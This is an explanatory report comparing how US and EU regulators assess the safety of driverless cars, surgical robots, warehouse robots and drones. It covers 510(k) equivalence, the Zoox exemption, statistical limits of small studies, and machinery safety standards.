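# What evidence regulators have accepted for the safety of autonomous vehicles, surgical robots, warehouse robots and drones

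## What regulators approve and what they ask to see

Driverless cars, surgical robots, warehouse robots and drones can all injure people, and software controls each of them partly or wholly. Vehicle safety law governs the cars, medical device law the surgical robots, machinery and workplace law the warehouse robots, and aviation law the drones. Most of this law was developed when people operated the machines. The laws differ on what a company must prove, to whom, and whether anyone checks before the machine is used, so the meaning of "approval" depends on which law applies.

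The machines also differ in how autonomous they are. A driverless car runs on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated limits while it is active. A typical warehouse robot carries shelves or bins along routes that its software picks, and many drones fly a programmed route while a remote pilot watches. Most surgical robots in use, if not all, work under human control as extensions of the surgeon's arms, according to The Medical Futurist's *Surgical Robots*. Their approvals therefore mainly show how regulators judge precise tools, and only marginally how they judge autonomous machines.

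### The forms an approval can take

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, which is called self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, writes standards for particular parts and functions of a car, such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. By law, a vehicle must meet every standard that applies to it before it can be sold, and the manufacturer must certify that it does, according to a 2020 NHTSA notice. NHTSA explains that the US government, unlike many others, does not approve vehicles before they go on sale. The agency does any checking afterwards. It can obtain vehicles to test, open investigations (which generally last 4 to 18 months) and require recalls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

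None of the federal standards tests whether software can drive a car by itself. NHTSA announced only in March 2026 that it would start writing performance requirements for automated driving systems (ADS) (*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026). So a company that puts an ADS into a car with a steering wheel and pedals can certify the car and sell it without any federal finding that the system drives safely. In most US deployments of cars that need no human driver, the cars have kept their manual controls and complied this way, according to the Congressional Research Service.

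Type approval reverses the order. An authority examines the design, and only then may the manufacturer sell vehicles built to it. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lays down what the maker of a driverless vehicle must hand over:

- a description of the ADS and the conditions in which it works
- the traffic scenarios chosen for testing, with the results and their uncertainty
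- a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks

A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the file. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, which is a set of audited processes for finding, reducing and tracking risks over the product's life. The manufacturer must report how the vehicles perform in use as well.

The certificate has a limited scope. The 2022 regulation covers only vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. Member states can still regulate how driverless vehicles circulate in traffic. A small-series scheme also caps each vehicle type at 1,500 registrations a year across the Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has begun to lift that cap, starting with valet parking.

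A permit allows a company to operate in a given place. American states differ widely in what they require. California is among the more demanding. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve an application before a manufacturer may deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads, even if no federal regulator has examined the vehicle. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker of an ordinary car to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads, across the conditions in which it intends to operate. The maker must also supply collision reports, records of certain braking events and breakdowns, and a description of its safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The DMV may consult outside experts and ask for more information.

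What if the design breaks a federal standard on purpose? A robotaxi with no driver's seat has little use for a windshield wiper, yet the standards call for one. The manufacturer can then apply for an exemption. NHTSA must publish the application, take public comment, and find both that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the vehicle safety statute and that at least one of four legal grounds holds. NHTSA lists the grounds as follows:

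- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would ease the development or field evaluation of a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
- It would ease the development or field evaluation of a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering that vehicle's safety.
- Compliance would keep off the market a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of nonexempt vehicles.

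An exemption is temporary and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Exempted vehicles get closer federal scrutiny than those that meet the standards. NHTSA describes the main purpose of exemptions as testing new technologies, but companies can use them commercially. In July 2026 the agency exempted a Zoox robotaxi from parts of eight standards because it judged the vehicle equally safe overall, according to its notice. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026), lists some of the conditions: trained remote assistants must be available at all times, the vehicle may not drive in adverse weather, the company must report monthly, and the agency may suspend or revoke its permission.

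In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews surgical robots before they can be sold. It clears most of them through a process called 510(k), according to *FDA Approved Surgical Robots* (2025), from the trade site Surgical Robotics Technology. The manufacturer must show substantial equivalence, meaning that the new device is as safe and effective as one already legally sold. Clearance applies to stated uses and, as the site notes, does not guarantee better outcomes. A device with no suitable predecessor goes through a different process, and for the riskiest devices the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical data.

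In the European Union, the maker of a surgical robot hires a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. The notified body examines the technical file and the company's quality system. The manufacturer then applies the CE marking to declare that the product conforms to EU law.

Warehouse robots carry the same CE mark, often after much less scrutiny. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces an older machinery directive in January 2027, covers industrial machines in general. For most of them, the manufacturer itself checks the design against the law's health and safety requirements, commonly by following published standards. Stricter procedures apply to listed categories with a serious inherent potential risk. Manufacturers need a notified body for the strictest part of the list,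 which covers categories with a further problem, such as a lack of adequate standards, recurring serious accidents of a similar kind, or uncertain methods for assessing a new technology's risks.

No federal agency in the United States approves warehouse robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration holds employers responsible for a safe workplace and can inspect and fine them. Private laboratories certify some robots against industry standards, often because customers want the certificate. Many warehouse robots in the United States and Europe therefore work near people without approval from any public authority.

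Drone regulators often approve a particular flight. The operator, who may not be the manufacturer, has to show that the flight is safe enough given the aircraft, the people below, the height and the precautions taken. A drone that needs no individual approval over an empty field may need one over a town. European law sorts flights by risk. The lowest category requires no authorization, the middle one generally requires the operator to submit a risk assessment to the national aviation authority, and the highest requires certification of the aircraft, much as for a crewed plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets small drones fly under standing rules and gives specific permission for operations outside them. NHTSA now does something similar for exempted driverless cars. Together with the exemption, it issues an "operational authorization", which it can change as the system develops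 or as safety problems appear.

The main routes in the two jurisdictions compare as follows.

| Machine | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Self-certification, with no official check before sale; exemption for designs that cannot comply; permits in some states | Type approval before sale; member states regulate use on the road |
| Surgical robots | FDA review before sale, mostly for substantial equivalence | Notified body assessment before sale, then CE marking |
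| Warehouse robots | No federal product approval; duties on the employer; voluntary private certification | Usually the manufacturer's own assessment and CE marking; notified body for some listed categories |
| Drones | Standing rules for ordinary small-drone flights; FAA permission for others | No authorization for low-risk flights; authorization of riskier operations; certification at the top |

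### Three yardsticks for "safe enough"

Whoever does the checking has to compare the machine with something. One option is a fixed risk target, a number that the design must meet. Designers of large airliners work to the rule that a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm such a figure by flying. A fleet that logs a million hours a year would wait a thousand years, on average, for one such event. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components and the way backups combine. If each of two independent control channels has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is

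(1/100,000) × (1/100,000) = 1/10,000,000,000,

or one in ten billion. The result is only as good as the word "independent". If the same power surge can knock out both channels, the true risk may be thousands of times higher.

Rules for driverless cars rely on a comparison with a human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that in June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. The wording in the January draft was "competent and careful", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The adjectives matter because ordinary crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so a system could beat the average and still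 drive worse than a careful person.

The EU's 2022 regulation falls somewhere between the two. It defines unreasonable risk as a level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, without specifying that the manual vehicle is driven carefully. But the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, and the European Commission requires it to take into account accident data where available, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art. The authority therefore has to judge both the criteria and the evidence that the manufacturer proposes.

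How a company should measure careful driving remains fairly open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a British proposal of May 2026, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept of a careful driver and would accept different approaches. A company might model a reference driver with a set reaction time and compare the ADS with that model in the same situation. Or it might specify how a careful driver behaves, for example by slowing beside a parked bus, and test for that behavior. Two companies could therefore meet the same legal test with results that no one can compare. According to a meeting record at GlobalAutoRegs, the draft UN rules relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A global regulation also does not bind anyone by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global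 Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country that has signed the underlying agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it.

The remaining benchmark is a product that regulators have already accepted. A surgical robot has to be as safe and effective as an earlier device, and the Zoox robotaxi had to match the overall safety of a car that meets all the federal standards. The regulator then doesn't have to decide how much risk is tolerable in absolute terms, but any weakness in the evidence for the older product carries over into the comparison.

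### Operating limits, faults and misjudgments

Evidence of safety always applies to particular conditions. For a driverless car, these are its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as roads, speeds, weather and hours. An airport shuttle might have an ODD of one loop road, in daylight, without snow, at up to 30 km/h. The manufacturer sets these limits. EU rules require the automated driving system (ADS) to detect them and bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it reaches one, and California requires the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside them. A narrow ODD makes evidence easier to gather because fewer things can happen on a loop road, but that evidence applies to fewer situations, so a year of faultless shuttle trips is a poor guide to how safely the vehicle would drive on a motorway.

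Within those limits, a machine can cause harm in two ways. Functional safety is protection against harm caused by faults in hardware or software. For example, if a wire to a car's brake sensor breaks, the car detects the fault and pulls over. Safety of the intended function is protection against harm that occurs when nothing is broken but the system perceives or decides badly. Low sun can dazzle a working camera so that the car fails to detect a cyclist. Adding backups is a weaker remedy here, because a second camera of the same kind would help if the first one's wire broke but may be dazzled by the same sun.

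California requires a safety case to address both. The EU regulation uses "operational safety" for roughly the second idea, and extends it to foreseeable misuse by passengers and other road users. California lists "operational safety" separately from both ideas, so assuming the term means the same thing in the two rulebooks can mislead.

A general-purpose robot is run by a large learned model and takes instructions for many tasks, including some its maker did not list in advance. The approvals described above start from a stated use: certain procedures for a surgical robot, certain roads for a car, and "a specific application" for machinery under EU law. If the list of tasks is open-ended, nobody can say in advance which situations the evidence must cover, or which careful human or accepted product the robot should match.

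## Equivalence to an accepted product: surgical robots and the Zoox robotaxi

The FDA has accepted equivalence to an existing product as evidence of safety for most surgical robots, and NHTSA has done the same for the Zoox robotaxi. A trained surgeon steers most of the instruments the FDA compares. NHTSA compared the Zoox vehicle with cars built to the federal standards, which do not cover the software that drives the robotaxi.

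### How a 510(k) submission works

The route takes its name from a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A submission goes through roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the US market. It can name more than one.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use. A new intended use ends the comparison.
3. It compares the technology, including mechanics, materials, energy and software. If a difference raises safety questions of a kind that the predicate did not raise, the comparison ends here too.
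4. For the remaining differences, it supplies data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

Most of the data come from the laboratory. Bench tests measure, for example, how accurately an arm moves and how many operations an instrument lasts. Engineers and surgeons may also try the robot on animals and cadavers. In human factors tests, people similar to the intended users carry out tasks with the device, including emergency tasks, while observers record their mistakes. The FDA asks for data from patients only where it thinks the other tests leave a question unanswered.

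In its letter to the company, the FDA finds only that the device is substantially equivalent for the listed uses and that the company may therefore sell it. Even in 2024, the standard letter referred to devices sold before May 28, 1976, when Congress enacted the present system, or to devices the agency has since reclassified. The legal category "endoscope and accessories" includes bite blocks and battery boxes as well as Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robots, which are electromechanical systems controlled by software.

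"Intended use" can also be very broad. One da Vinci model's intended use is to help control endoscopic instruments accurately in minimally invasive surgery. The indications, meaning the particular operations and patients, are narrower, and a company can add to them without going beyond the intended use.

### The evidence in four clearances

In 2019 Intuitive added throat surgery through the mouth to the uses of its da Vinci SP, a robot whose single arm passes a camera and up to three instruments through one opening. The FDA's file, republished by the consultancy Innolitics as *da Vinci SP Surgical System, EndoWrist SP Instruments, and Accessories*, describes the machine as unchanged since its previous clearance in May 2018. Intuitive's two predicates were that clearance and the older da Vinci Si, which the FDA had already cleared for this kind of throat surgery. Bench, animal and cadaver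 tests compared how well the two robots let surgeons reach the anatomy and complete the tasks.

Intuitive also ran a study without a control group at several hospitals, with 33 patients who had smaller malignant tumors of the throat. No patient suffered a serious adverse event related to the device, and no surgeon had to switch to open surgery. On average, operations took 49.6 minutes and patients lost 12.2 milliliters of blood. Intuitive then compared nine clinical measures with published results for 9,315 da Vinci Si patients. All nine fell within or below the 95% confidence intervals of the published figures.

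Zero events in 33 patients is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the device seriously injured a share *p* of patients, the chance that a study of this size would record no such injury is

(1 − *p*)³³,

which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 8.7%. With a true rate of one in twenty, the study would still have come out clean about 18% of the time. The comparison with published results has a separate weakness. Nobody assigned patients at random to one robot or the other, so the two groups may have differed in their tumors, surgeons or hospital care. The study makes a gross problem unlikely, and the laboratory comparison adds to that, but neither could establish that rare injuries are equally rare with both robots.

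The FDA found a reasonable likelihood that surgeons would use the robot for operations other than those listed and that this could cause harm. So it made Intuitive state on the label that nobody had established the robot's safety and effectiveness for general laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery. Intuitive needs a new 510(k) to change or remove that statement.

Four years later the FDA cleared a change to the way the same robot moves, and Intuitive submitted no clinical data. The new software feature lets the surgeon adjust the depth of the point around which the instrument arm pivots. In surgery through a small opening, an arm that pivots in the wrong place can strain the surrounding tissue. Innolitics' *da Vinci SP Surgical System* lists the evidence as software tests, a human factors evaluation and life testing. A bench test can show that the arm pivots where the surgeon tells it to, but before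 the feature is in use, it is harder to learn how often surgeons will choose a bad setting. Human factors tests answer that question only partly.

A May 2024 clearance relied instead on a great deal of patient data and no laboratory tests. The labels of the da Vinci X and Xi carried a warning that the evidence for their safety and effectiveness had not covered cancer outcomes such as survival. Intuitive wanted to drop this warning for radical prostatectomy, the removal of a cancerous prostate. According to Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System (IS4000); da Vinci X Surgical System (IS4200)*, the main analysis used insurance claims for 24,350 American men who had the operation between July 2007 and December 2014. It compared five-year survival rates after robotic and open surgery.

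Surgeons had chosen which operation each man got, so a direct comparison could mislead. The analysts therefore grouped the men by propensity score, the estimated chance that a man with his recorded characteristics would have robotic surgery, and compared men with similar scores. This method cannot adjust for differences that the claims do not record. The analysts then tested for non-inferiority, meaning that survival after robotic surgery was no worse than survival after open surgery by more than a preset margin. Robotic surgery met this standard at five years and at each year from six to ten. The analysts also checked how much bias from missing deaths it would take to change the result, and judged the result robust.

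The operations in the study's main analysis cannot have involved the da Vinci X, because the FDA's file number for its clearance shows that Intuitive applied in 2017. The Xi's file number dates from 2013, so most of the robotic operations must have involved older machines. The study is good evidence that robotic prostatectomy as a practice did not shorten lives. Applying it to the X and Xi requires assuming that they perform like their predecessors, which is again an argument from equivalence. The warning on the new label excludes overall survival after prostatectomy but still covers other cancer outcomes and operations.

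All three submissions extended one company's line of robots. A competitor, TransEnterix, had to show that its Senhance robot matched a rival's machine, the da Vinci Si. The FDA cleared Senhance in 2017, and the comparison drew on study data, real-world evidence and simulated use. The two robots can be compared despite their different hardware because a surgeon controls each from a console.

### De Novo: approval without a predicate

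If no suitable predicate exists, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to classify the device under the De Novo procedure, either directly or after the FDA has rejected a 510(k) because the device was not equivalent. The agency then has to find, without relying on an earlier product, that the available controls give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. The decision includes special controls, which are requirements written for that type of device. The new device can then serve as a predicate, and later devices of the type have to meet the same controls.

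The FDA authorized MIRA, a miniature robot from Virtual Incision, by this route in February 2024. The robot attaches to the operating table, and the surgeon uses its arms inside the abdomen to free the colon from surrounding tissue before removing part or all of the colon. The authorization covers adults who are at least 5 feet tall and weigh at least 100 pounds. The decision took more than ten months, although the law gives the FDA 120 days.

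The FDA wrote 15 special controls, which Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* reproduces. They call for:

- clinical data on injuries and on switches to open surgery
- animal tests, including later examination of the tissue
- tests of motion accuracy, instrument reliability and heating, with a hazard analysis of the software
- human factors tests, and a training program that every hospital must run before it may receive the robot
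- annual reports on complaints, adverse events and changes to the device

Each control addresses a risk. For example, the FDA lists surgeon error as a cause of repeat operations and injury to nearby organs. The controls for this risk are training, labeling, human factors tests, and animal, clinical and follow-up data.

The FDA authorized MIRA although the clinical study had included few patients from some groups, including African American and Asian patients, and few or none with certain bowel conditions. The agency identified these gaps and requires Virtual Incision to study those patients after authorization and confirm that the robot performs no worse in them. The company must enroll the first patient within 12 months of the FDA's approval of the study plan, half the patients within 36 months and all of them within 48. Hospitals may therefore use the robot for years on patients for whom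 there is still little evidence.

### How much the cleared robots decide

The surgeon supplies nearly all the judgment in these cases. A 2024 systematic review by Audrey Lee and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* shows how typical that was. They screened 37,981 FDA records, found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared from 2015 to 2023, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the robot does | Share of the 49 robots |
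|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's continuous control | 86% |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon sets up and starts | 8% |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan, which the surgeon approves, and carries it out | 6% |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes the decisions while a surgeon supervises | None |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs the operation without a surgeon | None |

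About 42 robots were at Level 1 and three at Level 3. Lee and colleagues also found that the FDA recognized only two of the robots as using machine learning, although marketing materials for others advertised it. Readers of the public files therefore could not reliably tell which robots used it. The search ended in December 2023, so these figures cover only robots that the FDA had judged by equivalence up to then.

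Research robots have gone further. In July 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, reported in *Science Robotics* on a robot that performed a central part of gallbladder removal by itself, placing clips and cutting between them. A model trained on recordings of human operators controlled the robot using camera images, and it succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders. The organs were outside the body, so there was no bleeding or breathing motion. By the arithmetic used above, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%.

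Such a robot would be difficult to clear through a 510(k). Its arms might well match those of an accepted machine, but the FDA would also have to consider whether its software recognizes anatomy and judges where to cut as well as a surgeon would, which was never an issue for a surgeon-controlled predicate. A De Novo request would fit better, or the full approval process for the riskiest devices. Either way, the FDA would need evidence about the robot's decisions, and the files for surgeon-controlled robots contain little that could serve as a model.

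### The Zoox exemption

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The company at first self-certified the vehicle as meeting all the federal standards, and in March 2023 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the basis for that certification. According to NHTSA, the agency inspected two vehicles and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report listing several apparent violations. Zoox then applied for an exemption. It first received a narrower one for demonstration rides without fares, and received the commercial exemption on July 30, 2026. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, calls this the first commercial exemption of its kind for an autonomous vehicle that carries passengers.

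The grant notice from NHTSA (2026) waives only parts of eight standards, which cover windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lamps and reflectors, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, window glass and crash protection. The exemption runs until July 31, 2028 and allows up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Zoox had 105 vehicles when NHTSA granted the exemption. The company may charge for rides but may not sell the vehicles to the public, as Carrier Management (2026) reported.

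According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, an applicant seeking a finding of equal overall safety has to describe how its vehicle departs from each standard and explain how the vehicle is at least as safe without meeting it. NHTSA then makes its finding about the vehicle as a whole.

Equivalence is harder to show for some standards than for others. Wipers, defrosters and mirrors help a person see out, so a vehicle that no person can drive doesn't need them for that purpose. NHTSA has proposed dropping the wiper and defroster rules for such vehicles. But a robotaxi's sensors still have to work in rain and frost, and no federal standard tests whether they do. The exemption addresses this gap by banning driving in adverse weather.

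The difficulty with brakes is partly that some requirements were written for a driver, such as those for a foot control and warning lights. Engineers can still measure the vehicle's stopping distance as they would any car's. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to separate the brake requirements for vehicles with and without manual controls while keeping the level of performance the same.

The waiver from the crash protection standards may be narrower than their titles suggest. NHTSA's planned changes to the interior impact and crash protection standards concern sun visors and warning labels, according to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox's application also includes an appendix on its airbag label. This suggests that the waiver mainly covers fittings and labels rather than how well the car protects people in a collision,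 but the evidence isn't conclusive. The rest of the public file includes the owner's manual, a guide for emergency crews, a sheet for rescuers, first responder training material, Zoox's answers to the agency's questions and a public version of its confidential appendices.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the vehicle's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to Carrier Management. But he added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system (ADS) operates appropriately.

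### How far NHTSA examined the driving

NHTSA does ask about the driving. Its guidance for such applications, as Sidley summarizes it, seeks:

- the system's operating limits and the way the company will monitor it
- the miles, trips and places in which the company has tested it, with and without a human on board
- the safety case and the safety management system
- the system's perception, its behavior in emergencies and around first responders, and what it does when something fails

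The guidance describes much of this as helpful rather than required. More importantly, NHTSA had no standard to judge it against. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that the grant notes the lack of performance requirements, and interprets this as an acknowledgment of the agency's limited authority over autonomous vehicles.

The legal comparison therefore leaves out how well the vehicle is driven. For a conventional car, federal standards cover the vehicle and states license the driver. When software replaces the driver, a finding that the vehicle is equivalent to a compliant car does not show that the software drives well. Only some states examine the software's driving before they let the vehicle operate.

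In the weeks before the exemption, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles after one of them drove into a smoky fire scene (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*). On July 8, Morrison wrote to developers of automated driving systems about a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders. He called the inability to detect and handle such situations a "functional insufficiency". The agency could still legally grant the exemption three weeks later, because the exemption rested on overall equivalence to a compliant vehicle, and the standards for such a vehicle include no test of conduct at a fire. The exemption is therefore not a federal finding that the robotaxi drives as safely as a careful person.

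NHTSA responds by setting conditions on how Zoox operates its vehicles. Zoox must use remote assistants, and it may not operate in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. It must tell the agency about major software and hardware releases and file monthly reports covering events such as lane departures, traffic citations and disengagements of the automated driving system. It must also hand over crash data, video and police reports by set deadlines. If NHTSA identifies an imminent risk, Zoox must be able to stop every vehicle, a requirement that Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch".

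Most of these terms are in the operational authorization, so NHTSA can change them without reopening the exemption. Zoox may request new locations, different terms or added vehicle capabilities, and the agency can agree, refuse or tighten the terms. In a letter to manufacturers, NHTSA (2025) argued that fixed conditions suit a changing technology poorly and had slowed earlier reviews. The agency added that its initial review can now focus on what the vehicle can currently do, without setting terms for everything it might do later.

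I think this is a sensible way to handle a system whose abilities change every few months. It also means that much of the safety judgment depends on later findings rather than the original one. The law requires public comment before an exemption, while the agency describes new authorizations as a way to change the terms quickly and promises to publish each one as it is issued. If the first authorization covers a few streets in fair weather and the fifth covers a whole region, the authorizations will have introduced most of the risk. The quality of the decisions will then depend on what the agency requires before each expansion, and neither the statute nor the guidance sets a threshold for expanding.

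### Small differences along a chain

Equivalence has a further problem when each new product becomes the standard for the next. Suppose a surgical robot causes serious injury in 1% of operations and each successor is worse by a twentieth, so that the second has a rate of 1.05%. After ten such steps the rate is

1% × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63%.

No single comparison would probably reveal the trend. A trial able to tell 1% from 1.05% with the usual statistical reliability would need more than 600,000 patients in each group, and the throat surgery study had 33 patients in all. The 1% and 1.05% rates are invented, and a successor may just as well be better than its predicate. But even if each device shows no detectable difference from its predicate, the last device could still be detectably worse than the first.

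Something like this has happened with a simpler device, a metal hip implant made by DePuy. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial of the implant itself, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed repeat surgery. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's claims of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The case shows that a long series of accepted comparisons can end in a bad product. It is not evidence that da Vinci systems have drifted, and the chain for robots is much shorter.

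The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) process was generally not designed to assess safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it. The FDA replied that the process should not be eliminated. In its 2014 guidance, the agency argued that equivalence decisions also reflect a judgment about how much regulatory control a type of device needs to be reasonably safe and effective. In 2018 the agency's leaders acknowledged that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old and said they wanted manufacturers to use newer ones. Using newer predicates would keep the comparison close to current technology, but would not by itself stop drift, because a newer predicate may already have drifted from earlier devices.

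Some of the agency's practices address drift better. For the SP's use in throat surgery, it accepted comparisons with the SP's own previous clearance and the older da Vinci Si, along with published results from thousands of patients. Comparing a device with an older, well-studied one makes drift easier to catch. Special controls also help because they set requirements that every later device of the type must meet, however its predicate performed. Manufacturers must also report injuries after clearance.

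The Zoox exemption is less exposed to drift because the law requires the vehicle to be compared with cars that meet all the standards rather than with the last exempted robotaxi. TTD, a federation of transport unions, opposed the application partly because of the precedent a grant would set. A precedent doesn't bind NHTSA to find the next vehicle equally safe, but it makes it easier for other companies to argue that equal hardware is enough. Morrison replies to such concerns that the agency can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. That protects the public only if the problems show up in the reports before they have hurt many people.

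## Design standards and component failure rates: warehouse robots

A company that sells a warehouse robot designs it to published standards, calculates how often the parts that protect people could fail, and tests those parts. The evidence mainly covers sensors, brakes and stop circuits, with very little on the software that plans the robot's routes. The company usually doesn't have to convince an agency that the robot is safe or show that it matches an earlier product.

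### From a hazard list to a declaration

Take a robot that carries loaded shelves along an aisle that people also use. Its maker goes through roughly these steps:

1. List the hazards. The robot could hit someone, trap a foot against a rack, tip over, drop its load or catch fire while charging.
2. Assess each risk by asking how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way.
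3. Reduce the risks, first through the design itself (a lower speed, rounded edges), then through guards and safety functions, and last through warnings and training. A safety function is a part of a machine whose job is to prevent injury, such as stopping when a person comes near.
4. Set a required reliability for each safety function.
5. Validate the result, by testing, calculating and inspecting whether each function works and is reliable enough.
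6. Document all this, then sign a declaration of conformity or obtain a test laboratory's certificate.

The hazards depend on the building as well as the robot, so two identical robots may need different precautions if one works beside a wall and the other beside a walkway. In its manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) calls for a separate risk assessment for each installation. The company that installs the robots, called the integrator, is responsible for that assessment.

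OSHA tells employers not to simply trust the integrator or settle for a visual inspection. A proper validation covers the drawings, the safety settings and tests of the sensors. Afterwards the employer can monitor a checksum, a short code computed from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has changed them.

Most robot makers in the European Union assess their own robots, and standards are voluntary. But once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a machine built to it has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers, according to *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the International Organization for Standardization's rules for industrial robots. The new EU machinery regulation also covers safety functions that rely on machine learning, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, and some of these need an outside assessment.

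### Which standard covers which robot

ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (2023), is the closest fit for a shelf-carrying robot. It covers driverless industrial trucks and names "autonomous mobile robot" as one example. The standard sets requirements and verification tests for braking, speed control, stability, load handling and the detection of people in the truck's path. It also has a mandatory annex on preparing the building, because the condition of the operating zone strongly affects whether the truck can run safely. It does not cover the added hazards of public areas, public roads or freezers.

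R15.08 is an American series of standards for industrial mobile robots, with each part written for a different party. Part 1 (2020) is for manufacturers and mainly covers robots used in structured or semi-structured workplaces where people have been trained to work with them. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the 2026 version of Part 1 as a reaffirmation with no technical changes. Part 2 (2023) covers fitting robots and fleets to a particular site. The trade association A3 (2026) published Part 3 in April 2026 for companies that use the robots. Its scope includes managing later changes to the robots or their surroundings.

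ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, which are mostly arms. Its first part treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since an arm has no task until someone gives it a gripper, an object and a program. The second part covers the finished application, in which the same arm can hold a box of tissues or a hot metal bolt. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" on the ground that only an application can be validated as collaborative.

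The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 excludes medical and household robots, any place open to the public, and the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. A wheeled picking robot therefore needs ISO 10218 for its arm and ISO 3691-4 or R15.08 for its base. The mobile-robot draft described in ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots — Part 1* excludes robots that have to balance actively and may fall when power is cut, leaving them to a separate project.

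Revising ISO 10218 took nearly eight years (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). The United States adopted the new edition later in 2025 as R15.06 and added a part for users (The Robot Report, *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots*, 2026).

### What OSHA does without approval before sale

There are "currently no specific OSHA standards for the robotics industry", according to OSHA's *Robotics*. The agency lists R15.06 and similar documents as guidance and notes that they are not OSHA regulations. Its general rules still require employers to guard dangerous machinery and to cut off and lock out power before anyone services it.

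Although the inspectors' manual isn't a rule either, OSHA may use it to support a citation under the guarding and lockout rules or the General Duty Clause, according to *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a summary by the law firm Orr & Reno. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards. After an accident, a voluntary standard can therefore serve as legal evidence that the industry recognized the hazard and knew how to reduce it.

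### How reliable a safety function must be

ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, for example when a scanner keeps reporting a clear aisle whatever is in front of it. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* reproduces the ranges below from the standard's 2006 edition. The last column converts each upper limit into hours.

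| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | More than 10,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | More than 100,000 hours |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | More than 333,000 hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | More than 1 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | More than 10 million hours |

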